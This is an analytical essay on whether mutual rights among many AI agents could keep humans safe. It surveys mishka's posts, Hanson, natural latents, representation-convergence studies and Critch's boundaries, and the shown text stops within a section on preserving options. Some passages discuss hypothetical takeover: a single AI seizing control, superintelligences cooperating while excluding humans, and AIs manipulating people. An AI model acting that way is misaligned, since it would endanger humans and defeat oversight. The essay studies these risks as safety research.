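# Mutual respect for rights among AI agents as a route to safety when human concepts may not carry over

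## What is proposed and what it assumes

Most research on the safety of advanced AI aims to make AI systems want what humans want. A smaller body of writing, much of it in blog posts and forum comments, explores how safety could come from the way AI systems treat one another. These writers expect there to be many AI agents of very unequal ability, and suggest that humans could live safely among them if the agents held one another to general rules that protect every individual, strong or weak, human or artificial.

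Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals match what humans want. An agent is a system that pursues goals by making plans and acting on them, rather than only answering questions. A superintelligence is an AI system far more able than any human at nearly every intellectual task. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for giving AI systems legal rights. They warn that companies may build systems that can carry out long-term plans in the real world, and that some of these systems will be "misaligned", meaning they pursue goals humans do not want.

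An agent's capability level is how much it can achieve compared with the agents around it. Its power is what it can take, defend or destroy in a conflict. The two usually go together, but a highly capable system has very little power if someone else can switch off its computer. A rights arrangement is a set of general protections that many agents observe and enforce among themselves. It can exist without courts or written laws, and the agents need not share goals or like one another.

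How much any one AI system's values matter depends on how many systems hold power. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), contrasts two futures. In "AI monotheism", one system repeatedly improves its own design until it outstrips all the others and takes control of everything. Its values then determine what happens to everyone, so aligning it is almost the only task that matters. *The Problem*, a document that calls for forceful government action, likewise warns that building superintelligent systems with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. In "AI polytheism", perhaps trillions of AI systems compete in some economic or military equilibrium. Millidge thinks few people have worked out what such a world would be like.

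Some writers find the second future more likely. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett’s Shortform*, expects that no individual AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could first appear in a group of cooperating agents that have complementary skills but no general ability individually, and that safety researchers have studied this case far less than that of a single AGI system. They propose that people design "sandbox economies" for AI agents, which are closed or partly closed markets with audits, reputation systems and oversight. A rights arrangement of the kind discussed here would depend more on the agents themselves, because they would have to maintain the rules for their own reasons, even after they became too capable for any human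 to supervise.

### The argument in mishka's posts

*Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety* (2023), a post on the discussion site LessWrong by the pseudonymous contributor mishka, is the fullest statement of the proposal, though it is labelled "initial thoughts". Mishka imagines a population of superintelligent systems that keep redesigning themselves and building successors. Such a population would go through several "sharp left turns", sudden jumps in ability after which earlier safety work may no longer hold. Mishka argues that there is no reason why values imposed by humans from outside would survive a series of these jumps. Mishka considers this the hardest technical difficulty in alignment and the main reason people cannot simply hand the safety problem to AI systems smarter than themselves.

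Survival is mishka's first candidate for a goal the AI population would hold for its own sake. Systems far better at physics than humans might discover technologies much more dangerous than nuclear energy, and a careless experiment or a war could then destroy every AI along with everything else. The population would have to decide how much freedom to allow its members, which experiments to forbid, and how to keep its ever smarter offspring committed to the same precautions. Mishka expects this concern to last through self-improvement, unlike a human instruction, because every member has an interest in preventing that destruction.

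A common interest in survival does not make each agent careful, because an agent that runs a risky experiment keeps the gain while everyone shares the danger. Humans face the same problem with their own dangerous technologies, and mishka grants that their success has been rather limited. A population of AIs could also solve this problem completely and still have no use for humans.

In the 2023 post, mishka tries to include humans by basing protection on sentience, defined as having subjective experience. If many of the AI systems have continuous experience over long periods and want it to continue, each will want the others to respect its interests. A rule that protects only some sentient beings is risky for any of these systems, because the criteria might change as the population evolves and exclude it. A rule that takes account of all sentient beings carries the least risk of exclusion,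 and it also covers humans. As mishka says, the argument works only if sentient systems keep enough influence in the AI population throughout its development, and nobody can assume in advance that any of its members will be sentient.

In comments on LessWrong in 2024, mishka offered a later version that does not depend on sentience, arguing that people understand sentience too poorly to say which systems have it. This version is based on the rights of individuals and leaves open whether they have experiences. It relies on each agent's uncertainty about how strong it will be in the future compared with others. Agents would still compete, within limits they set collectively. mishka compares this arrangement to a very successful social democracy that is friendly to entrepreneurs.

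The comments suggest that the rules might give individuals a say in matters that affect them. Outsiders should not interfere with what a group does among its own members unless it seriously endangers those outsiders, as a religious ritual would if it involved making an enhanced virus. The rules would protect humans as individuals and give them no special standing for being human.

The agents would govern themselves without a central authority, through a distributed but well-connected system, and would need wide discussion and consensus before anyone did something very dangerous. The system would also have to grow safer over time, since small risks add up. If the population ran a 1 per cent risk of destroying itself every year, its chance of lasting a century would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of lasting five centuries would be below 1 per cent. For the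 population to have a chance of surviving indefinitely, the yearly risk has to keep falling quickly enough that the total over all future years is finite.

Dropping sentience from the rule replaces one doubtful assumption with another. Unlike a rule about all sentient beings, which plainly includes humans, a rule about individuals includes them only if the agents count a human as an individual of the relevant kind. A population of AIs might settle on a notion of the individual that fits only persistent software.

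According to mishka, humans could not impose any of this on systems smarter than themselves, but they could help set favourable starting conditions and begin research that AI systems would later join and eventually lead. The 2023 post mentions work on how AI systems can inspect their own and one another's workings, on cooperation and competition among many agents, on moral reasoning, and on which goals and constraints stay fixed when a system rapidly improves itself.

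### The stated assumptions

The argument from individual rights assumes a world with many powerful agents that last a long time, have long-term goals and care about their own continued existence. These agents must also keep a good share of all power. Because the argument depends on these conditions, mishka calls it incomplete. Humans and their organisations meet the conditions well enough, but AI systems may not. Developers can copy an AI model and run thousands of instances at once, which makes it unclear whether the individual is the model, the instance or a single conversation. Millidge adds that agents might merge, pooling their goals in a joint successor, where humans would have had to trade or cooperate. In another comment, mishka concedes that an AI population not made up mostly of individuals would be unfamiliar and difficult to reason about.

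The 2023 post also assumes that the AI population is not too fragmented and that its parts can communicate with one another. Otherwise, agents in one part could not learn of a violation in another or respond to it.

The argument requires many agents to keep a good share of the power, so it also assumes that no single agent dominates. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, describes the limiting case, in which an agent more powerful than the rest of the world combined need not worry about the law because it already has a majority by itself. The proposal therefore does not help in Millidge's monotheistic future, where one agent dominates.

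mishka says in a note that the approach does not cover the transition to superintelligence, and that this period might be particularly vulnerable. This is a large omission, because a rights arrangement that would be stable once it existed would not help if one system seized control first, or if humans lost their bargaining position before the rules took hold.

### Lasting values and shared concepts

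The 2023 post claims that agents will not be motivated to keep imposed values, but gives little argument for this. One reply is that an agent with a goal has a reason to protect that goal when it redesigns itself, since a successor with different aims would not pursue it. If designers gave the first system the right values, that system might work hard to pass them on. This reply works only if the system can predict how a redesign will affect its goals, and cares about the values themselves rather than a proxy that training happened to reward. But mishka's proposal also needs some stability of this kind, because agents' concern for their own future must survive the same redesigns.

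A further premise, which mishka's argument does not require, is that an AI agent's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world, may not match ours. An AI could remain committed to a rule against harming persons while its concept of a person changed until it no longer included any humans. It would be a different failure if an AI still identified persons as humans do but stopped caring what happened to them. Better methods of instilling motives would help with the second problem but not the first.

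The rights arrangement relies on human concepts such as "individual", "interest", "danger" and "consult", which may not carry over to AI agents. Agents that divide up the world differently could each follow the rule as they understood it and still violate it as others understood it. The possibility that human concepts won't carry over also makes the ordinary approach to alignment look harder, which might draw someone towards a rights arrangement. But anyone who gives up on human values for that reason needs a rule that does not depend on the same concepts.

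### Two related ideas

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor called ozb suggested instilling a similar attitude through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Developers would place an AI agent among others of very different intelligence, so that nearly every agent could expect to meet one much smarter than itself. The environment would reward tit-for-tat (answering cooperation with cooperation and betrayal with betrayal) with a strong bias towards cooperation, for instance by making agents work together to get the resources they need. Several weaker agents could defeat a stronger one together. Agents would also learn to detect and defeat newcomers that upset the balance.

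The hope is that agents would learn to respect less intelligent beings because they want more intelligent ones to respect them. The proposal is an untested sketch, and ozb admits to not having thought it through. The one person who replied compared it to a "simbox", a simulated world in which developers would raise and test AI systems, and said the most likely candidates for general AI were already "out of the box", connected to the outside through software interfaces. The proposal also faces a difficulty under mishka's premise, because respect for weaker agents that comes from training is itself a value imposed from outside. It might not survive the agent's later redesigns unless the agent still had a reason to hold it in the world it actually lived in.

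Hanson had argued for rules over values years earlier, in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009). He was responding to a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots, his word for AI systems in general, must have the right values. Hanson compares the problem to having to leave one country and choose another. Few people would choose by consulting surveys of the inhabitants' values. They would look for a place where they could prosper without fearing for their lives or property. He thinks people should judge robots the same way. While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, humans should want them to be productive, law-abiding partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans are like retirees choosing a country, because they have few skills to sell and mostly need others to respect their property. If robots keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among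 themselves, Hanson expects human savings to buy a comfortable, though not central, place in the new world.

Hanson and mishka both tie human safety to rules that AI agents need for their own purposes. Hanson relies more on existing institutions, especially property. He also addresses the transition in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, written the day after his first post, where he makes safety depend on robots staying well integrated into society and gaining power gradually and peacefully, respecting the existing law at each step. One reader of the first post asked why engineers who could build robots to value obedience to law would not give them other good values too, which is a fair question if obedience to law has to come from design. Another answered that shared law would protect people only if it included effective ways to prevent the centralisation of power.

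### What has to hold

For a rights arrangement to keep humans safe, several conditions must all hold. The agents need a rule that they can all apply to the same cases, even if their concepts differ. Strong agents need a reason to want the rule, even when they would gain by breaking it. Power must be spread so that no agent or coalition (a group that pools its power against outsiders) can gain by ignoring everyone else. The agents must be able to detect violations and be willing to punish them, even when the victim is someone else. The protections must also extend to humans, who may by then be among the weakest parties and have little to offer in return.

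The protection fails if any one of these conditions fails. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time. They are probably not independent, since a clear rule makes violations easier to detect, and reliable punishment gives strong agents another motive to comply. The other conditions do least to ensure that humans are covered, because AI agents could agree on a clear rule, want it, enforce it well and keep the peace among themselves for as long as they existed, while still excluding humans from membership.

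## Why AI agents might not share human concepts

Suppose a population of AI agents adopts a rule against harming persons, and one of them later builds a dam that floods an inhabited valley. The agent's concept of a person might have changed since it adopted the rule, or it might not care about persons. It might also never have had a concept that matches "person", so it would not recognize that the rule covers the villagers.

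People often confuse these failures because the valley floods in every case, but the remedies differ. An agent that lacks the concept has to learn it or be given a rule written in terms it does have. An agent whose concepts change needs a way to restate its old commitments in its new concepts.

The rights proposal deals mainly with indifference, since it gives each agent a selfish motive to keep the rule. That motive might also help when concepts change, because agents that still want protection have a reason to restate the rule in their new terms. But they would restate it to cover themselves, and the new version could leave out humans. The proposal does not help with an agent that never had a concept of a person or an individual.

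In *Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety*, mishka compares the human-centred view of AI safety to Earth-centred coordinates in astronomy, and expects more progress from "invariant" viewpoints, which stay the same when the observer changes. Finding out whether a rule about individuals can be based on invariant concepts would take both mathematics and experiments.

### Goals written in an outdated model

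In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc uses the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent replaces its ontology and its goal no longer has a definite meaning. In one of his examples, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, its goal refers to things that its new model may not contain. The agent still has the goal but can no longer tell which states of the world satisfy it.

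A smaller example shows what a repair would involve. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end, so it gives the fourth location a value of 1 and the others 0. It can move left or right, and its sensor reports whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The new model has no "fourth of four" for the goal to refer to.

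De Blanc's solution is a translation table that gives each new location a set of probabilities over the old ones. The agent values a new location at the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities. A program searched for the pair of tables, one in each direction, that let each model best predict the other's movements and sensor readings. In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor matched the same end of the old one. The second and fourth locations matched the old second and third, and the middle location matched each of those two with about equal probability. The right-hand end therefore got the value 1 and every other location got 0, which is what most people would expect.

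The corridor is an easy case because the sensor marks the ends. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four locations, the same table would have given a value of 1 to the fourth of the five locations and about 0.5 to the middle one. The original goal doesn't determine whether those values are right. A rule about persons could have the same problem if an agent's new model replaced separate persons with processes that copy, pause and merge.

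De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite list of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. He also considers avoiding the problem by defining goals over the agent's sensory inputs, which do not change when its model does. He finds this unsatisfactory because people want AI systems to change the world, and an agent that cares only about its inputs may seek to manipulate them.

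One objection is that hardly anyone now builds AI systems by defining a goal in terms of a hand-made model of the world. Training shapes a system's goals and its model together, so goals that carry over well to new situations might also carry over to new models. People still cared about their families after physicists found that solid bodies are mostly empty space, and De Blanc suggests studying how humans reinterpret their values in such cases. But people kept their concepts of everyday objects after that discovery, and their minds stayed much the same. Neither has to be true of agents that redesign themselves.

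### The claim that AI thought is alien

AI agents may never have had human concepts to lose. A well-known version of this claim appears in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, first published the list in 2022. He claims that an AI's thoughts are not built from the concepts humans use and that it is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Nobody could read its internal numbers, and he thought that what lay behind them would very likely not translate into human thinking even if someone could. He also didn't expect training on human writing to make an AI think like a human, because he thought words expose only the surface of human thought.

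GPT-3's opacity was no more evidence of alien concepts than of familiar ones, and researchers have since found many features inside language models that people can interpret. Yudkowsky's list also includes a reason to expect shared concepts. A false belief makes a system's predictions go wrong, and training then corrects the belief, but nothing in the world corrects a goal in the same way. Capable systems should therefore come to agree about what will happen, even if they want different things.

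But two agents can agree about what will happen without sharing the same concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two theories can make identical predictions yet have entirely different internal structures. An AI could forecast human behaviour perfectly using a model in which no single element corresponds to a person.

### When concepts are sure to translate

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the idea that the world favours certain concepts, so that very different minds learning about the same surroundings end up with roughly the same ones. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer some everyday evidence for it. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which they could do only if they had already narrowed down what the word might refer to. Engineers can also graft parts of one neural network onto another or merge two networks, and the result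 often works.

Their main contribution is a theorem about when one agent's concept is certain to be expressible in another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each learn a model of the same environment. They observe two parts of it, X₁ and X₂, which could be two regions of space or two moments in time. Each model also contains a latent variable, a quantity the agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Latent variables stand in for concepts here. Let A be Alice's and B be Bob's. The theorem uses these conditions:

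- Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, so P_Alice(X₁, X₂) = P_Bob(X₁, X₂).
- Mediation: each agent's latent explains everything that connects the two parts, so that once its value is known, one part gives no further information about the other. For Alice, P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A), and the same holds for Bob with B.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Alice's latent, so A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

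Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent. They prove that, given agreement and mediation, Alice can be sure her latent is a function of whatever latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural.

The proof starts from redundancy, which means that X₁ alone determines A, and so does X₂. In Bob's model, B accounts for all the information the two parts share, so B must determine A. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, and Alice's latent can be a function of both only if each part determines it. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each can translate the other's exactly.

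Temperature is a good example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring any sizeable chunk gives the temperature of the whole (redundancy). Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk reveals almost nothing about a distant one (mediation). So if a physicist from another civilisation could explain everything that two distant chunks have in common, their theory would include temperature, under whatever name.

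Even for a gas, the conditions hold only approximately. The theorem allows for this by measuring, in bits, how uncertain one latent remains when the other is known. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of someone who flips a biased coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, starting with no idea of the bias. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. A cruder concept is the median of the first batch, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. The second batch nearly always has the same median, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits.

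The theorem's bound is the error in mediation, which is zero here, plus twice the error in redundancy. So anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. The translation works in only one direction, because knowing that the majority was heads does not reveal the bias.

Almost all of this small average doubt comes from coins within about 0.03 of an even bias, for which either majority is almost equally likely. For a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, there is practically no doubt. The same could be true of a shared concept of a person. Agents might agree about every adult human but disagree about copies, merged minds and paused programs, which are exactly the cases that a population of AIs would have to argue over.

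The theorem does not show that "person" or "harm" is a natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if there is a quantity that each of the two parts of the world determines on its own, and the parts are independent once that quantity is known. Many pairs have no such quantity. The theorem also requires the two agents to divide the world into the same parts and make the same predictions about them. A superintelligence would predict many things better than humans could, so the guarantee would cover only matters that humans already predict equally well. Even then, B only contains the information needed to work out A. Bob may never have worked it out, and may not care about the answer.

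Wentworth and Lorell also give a less formal reason to expect natural latents in many minds. A natural latent is the smallest quantity that explains the connection between two parts of the world, so a system with limited capacity has reason to store it instead of something more elaborate.

### Whether trained models converge

Experiments on neural networks can test how far this happens. A network turns each picture or sentence it processes into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Items that the network treats as similar get similar numbers, so researchers can check whether two networks place the same items close together.

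In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on the same statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They took 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, and counted how many were the same. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

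Some of the apparent convergence came from the size of the models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that wide networks score higher on many similarity measures even when they have nothing in common, and that deep networks have more layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between language ability and centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of overall similarity, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between language ability and the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree about which items are close to one another, but not about how close they are.

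Agreement between image and language models can correlate strongly with ability and still be low. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found an overlap of 0.135 on the original 1,024 pairs, meaning an image and its caption shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the overlap fell to 0.008. In a small collection, two models can pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the caption with another about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but differ on the detail within them. They also found that more recent language models no longer came steadily closer to vision models.

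Two later studies disagree about how far this agreement goes. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared models by the shortest set of links that joined all the items in each one. More capable models agreed more on these links too, which suggests that convergence extends beyond nearest neighbours, but the trend weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that about 88 per cent of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the comparison mostly repeated the earlier nearest-neighbour test.

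Shi and colleagues also think the correction for size may have removed a real trend, because Gröger and colleagues applied it to the best match over all layers. With fixed layers, larger language models still tended to score higher on overall similarity. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues measured to the test becoming stricter as the collection grew, since the ten nearest neighbours then lie much closer together. They regard whether the whole representation converges as an open question.

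The stricter test may be the relevant one for a rights arrangement. Broad categories are enough to tell a human from a lorry, but finer distinctions are needed to tell consent from submission under threat, or a risky experiment from a safe one. The evidence that image and text models agree is weakest for these finer distinctions. The tests also leave out most of what a rule on conduct would cover. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) observes that researchers have studied convergence in vision and language but have hardly looked at models that predict how actions change the world.

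*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that similar internal structure does not settle what a model represents. Suppose a model enters an internal state whenever it sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night. The state could mean "horse", with occasional mistakes, or "horse or dimly lit cow". Two models could match on every test item and still differ on the first unfamiliar case.

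Models can also behave alike when their representations do not match, as in studies that Koepke and colleagues cite. This can work in favour of shared rules, because agents that follow a common rule need to reach the same verdicts about the same cases, and they might do so with very different internal structures.

### Chess concepts that humans lacked

All this evidence comes from models that learned from human material, such as photographs people chose to take and captions people wrote, so some of the similarity may come from humans rather than from the world. AlphaZero, built by the AI company DeepMind, is a better test in this respect because it learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

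AlphaZero nevertheless learned much of what human players know. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) compared its internal representations with human chess concepts and found many strong correspondences, although the network started with none of these concepts and was never trained on human games.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and humans did not. They searched its internal activity for patterns behind plans of several moves. They kept a pattern only if it held information absent from the representations of human games and if another AI system could learn it from examples. Then they chose chess positions that illustrated each concept and gave them to four top grandmasters, who tried to solve one set, studied AlphaZero's analysis of that set, and then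 tried new positions based on the same concepts.

All four scored higher on the new positions, rising from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. Some of AlphaZero's ideas broke ordinary principles of play. In one line, it provoked a small pawn move early so that it could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position.

The study was small, with each grandmaster seeing between 36 and 48 positions. The positions before and after the teaching may have differed in difficulty, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The teaching did not always work. One player found AlphaZero's move in a position before the lesson but missed it in a related position afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest the concept may be hard to learn because humans and AlphaZero have different priorities. Humans like to bring the king to safety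 early, while AlphaZero gives more weight to space and active pieces. Several times, grandmasters also mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else. They understood the idea well enough to consider it but gave it less weight than AlphaZero did. Similarly, an AI could understand the concept of a person but give human interests less weight than humans do.

Concepts that only machines have are not in themselves a danger to humans. For a rule about persons to work, AI agents must have the human concept of a person, but they can have many other concepts too. If the agents framed their rules in concepts that only they have, however, humans might be unable to tell what the rules required. The grandmasters' results suggest that experts can learn some of these concepts from a system that lays out its reasoning. But the grandmasters and AlphaZero shared the same board, pieces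 and definition of winning. AI agents and humans may not have that much in common when they discuss what counts as a person.

### Who shares concepts with whom

AI agents could share concepts with one another and not with humans, and some evidence supports this. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged their collection of items, agreement between image models and text models fell sharply, but agreement between models of the same kind held steady. Agents with similar designs and training might therefore understand one another well. The theorem on natural latents gives a further reason, since it requires agents to make the same predictions, and agents of similar ability are more likely to do so. Such agents could keep a clear and stable rule among themselves that left humans out. Yudkowsky expects a similar outcome for a different reason. He thinks superintelligences will cooperate with each other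 and not with humanity, because humans cannot reason reliably about superintelligences' code.

AI agents might not share concepts with each other either. Companies build them in different ways for different purposes, and agents that redesign themselves could become more different over time. Each agent would then have the same difficulty understanding the others that humans have. An arrangement to respect each other's rights would be harder to set up, and the agents would often disagree about whether someone had broken a rule. But any rule they agreed on would have to work without relying on one agent's concepts. Such a rule would be more likely to cover humans than one written for agents that already understood each other.

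## What rights could mean to agents with different concepts

A rule that protects individuals' rights needs a concept of the person who holds the right and of the harm others may not do to them. It also needs a concept of consent, because the holder can usually permit what the rule would otherwise forbid, as a patient does before an operation. The proposal is meant to work even if AI agents do not share human concepts, but such a rule would depend on their sharing these three.

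The objection is partly right, although a rights arrangement needs far fewer concepts than full alignment with human values. An AI could leave people unharmed without understanding friendship or beauty. But a mistake about one of the few concepts it does need would be much more serious than a strange idea of beauty, which might lead it to build ugly cities. If it had a strange idea of what a person is, for example, it might demolish cities with people still in them.

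Researchers and forum writers have suggested, sometimes only in passing, four less demanding substitutes: a causal boundary around each living system, the range of options open to it, entries in a public register, and a duty to consult. One case shows how they differ. Suppose a group of AI agents builds a computing centre on empty, unowned land beside a town of 10,000 people. Over thirty years, heat from the machines makes the town too hot to live in. The agents never touch a resident, enter a house or threaten anyone, but most people would still say they had wronged the town.

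### Boundaries between a system and its surroundings

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch defines a living system without mentioning persons, harm or preferences. He divides the world into the system's interior, its boundary and its environment. The boundary has a passive part, which the environment mainly controls, and an active part, which the interior mainly controls. In a person, these are roughly perceptions and actions. The interior and the environment affect each other only, or almost only, through the boundary, and the system makes decisions that maintain this structure. A cell inside its membrane fits the definition. Critch also counts a fence around a yard and a national border as boundaries.

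This is close to what statisticians call a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates two parts of a model, so that anyone who knows the blanket learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) gives the example of light, which acts on the eyes, which then send signals to the brain. The light does not act on the brain directly. Critch measures how far a real system falls short of this ideal by its "infiltration":

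Infiltration = average over time of I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Here V′ and A′ are the interior and the active boundary one moment later. I is conditional mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing E improves a prediction of V′ and A′ for someone who already knows V, A and P. If infiltration is zero, the environment affects the system only through its passive boundary. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines a violation as infiltration across a human's blanket. A stabbing is a violation because what happens inside the body then depends directly on the knife. Some infiltration always occurs, for instance when people breathe in viruses, so a workable rule would need a threshold.

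Critch also has a substitute for consent. Two single-celled organisms sometimes open their membranes to exchange DNA. If one opens up in a way that leaves the other's decision-making intact, and the other then opens up too, Critch says the boundary has been crossed but not violated. A rule about boundaries needs something like this. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), the AI safety researcher known as davidad points out that an overzealous protector of boundaries would otherwise stop a surgeon from removing a tumour. But someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint is also making a decision, and the definition includes no reason why that decision should count for less than the patient's.

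In the town example, defining a violation as infiltration would permit the computing centre. Hot air warms the body through the skin. Someone who knew the exact state of a resident's skin and lungs would learn almost nothing more about the body from the surrounding air, so infiltration stays near zero until the body fails. Infiltration also measures information rather than damage. If a poison seeped into everyone at the same rate in every possible history, knowing about it would not improve anyone's predictions, and infiltration would again be zero.

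Critch does say that a living system survives only if its environment is "sufficiently hospitable", and the heat makes the town inhospitable. But this describes what a system needs. If it were made a rule, every agent would have to keep every other agent's surroundings hospitable, and computers that run best in the cold and people who need warmth would both have claims on the same valley. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad agrees that clean air and clean water would probably need rules of their own. A bearable temperature would too. One commenter there points out that everyone breathes out carbon dioxide, asks how much of a toxin someone may give another person before it becomes a violation, and doubts that a single rule could settle it.

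*Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes davidad's view that boundary rules could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. He thinks such rules could still make human extinction unlikely. The paper replies that no finite list of rules would ensure this, and that agents who only refrained from interfering with one another's boundaries could still create a dystopia for humans. The overheated town is a small example of how that might happen.

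The definition also fails to cover manipulation. An AI's words reach a person through the eyes or ears, so a lie that ruins someone's life doesn't count as infiltration. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* argues that knowing an attacker can use only the proper channels helps little, and that a human facing a superintelligence might be safe only by taking in nothing for a very long time. Critch would add a norm that anyone let into another's mind should put only true and helpful beliefs there, but "helpful" is the kind of human concept the definition was supposed to avoid.

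### Whether different minds would settle on boundaries

Critch starts with boundaries because very different minds might recognise them. He defines them using only information and causation, so an agent can locate one without knowing what the system inside it wants. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* he guesses that respect for boundaries is a Schelling point, a choice that parties make without consulting each other because each expects the others to make it. He calls this speculation, though he thinks there is a theorem to find.

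In *acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch extends the idea to civilisations that can never contact one another. Each could still reason about which norms a wide range of beings would accept, and adopt those norms expecting others to do the same. He thinks these norms probably include some about boundaries. He contrasts "You should get my consent before entering my home" with a norm of copying each season's fashions. Most people find the fashion norm shallower, and Critch thinks this is because it has nothing to do with boundaries.

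Wei Dai, replying to *acausal normalcy*, asks why such civilisations would settle on norms when each could work out its own values and merge them with everyone else's into one joint goal. He adds that many of them might be AIs that their makers failed to align, and that the norms of such AIs would be hard to predict. Critch answers that merging is itself a risky opening of boundaries, since the parties must first decide whether, how, and how much to merge.

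Sharing a concept of a boundary would not make agents respect it, because an agent can also use that concept to violate the boundary. Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey these norms, and he says that his argument does not solve AI safety.

The agents would also have to identify the same boundaries. People move about, so the physical variables that make up a person's boundary keep changing. Scott Garrabrant, who works on related mathematics, comments on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* that both sides might control some parts of a boundary, or neither might. The agents would also need a list of the systems that count, because even bacteria have boundaries and no agent can respect them all. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad agrees that he mainly means the boundaries around moral patients (beings whose interests matter morally), namely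 humans. People could sensibly write that list, but it brings back the concept of a person. Without that concept, agents that agree about causes, thresholds and decisions could still disagree about whom to protect.

### Preserving others' options

Another approach looks at what a being could do next and forbids others to take too much of that away. It grew out of research on helpfulness. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained AI agents to help another agent, the leader, without telling them its goal. They reasoned that being able to reach many future states is useful for almost any goal, so a helper can open a door for someone without knowing where they are going. They tried three measures of the leader's "choice":

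- Discrete choice is the number of different states the leader could be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is H(Sₙ) = −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the leader is in state s after n steps. It is highest when many states are equally likely.
- Immediate choice is the same quantity calculated for the leader's next action only.

The helper then chose the behaviour that maximised the sum of γᵗ × C(sₜ) over all future times t, where C is one of these measures and γ is a number below 1 that gives later times less weight. A helper could have raised this sum without helping, by moving at random, because its own position is part of the state of the world. Franzmeyer and colleagues prevented this by measuring how varied the future was given the helper's actions.

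In one test, the leader could reach an apple only while the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that their helpers did about as well across three simulated environments as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. They also report situations where giving the leader more choice was bad for it.

Entropic choice reflects what people are likely to do, which may differ a great deal from what they could do. A resident who is equally likely to go to any of eight places has an entropic choice of 3 bits, and closing four of the places lowers it to 2. If another resident is at home 93 per cent of the time and at each of the other seven places 1 per cent of the time, closing all seven, including the hospital, lowers his entropic choice by only about 0.56 bits. The measure also counts luck as choice, as with refugees who might end up in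 any of ten camps but have little say in which one.

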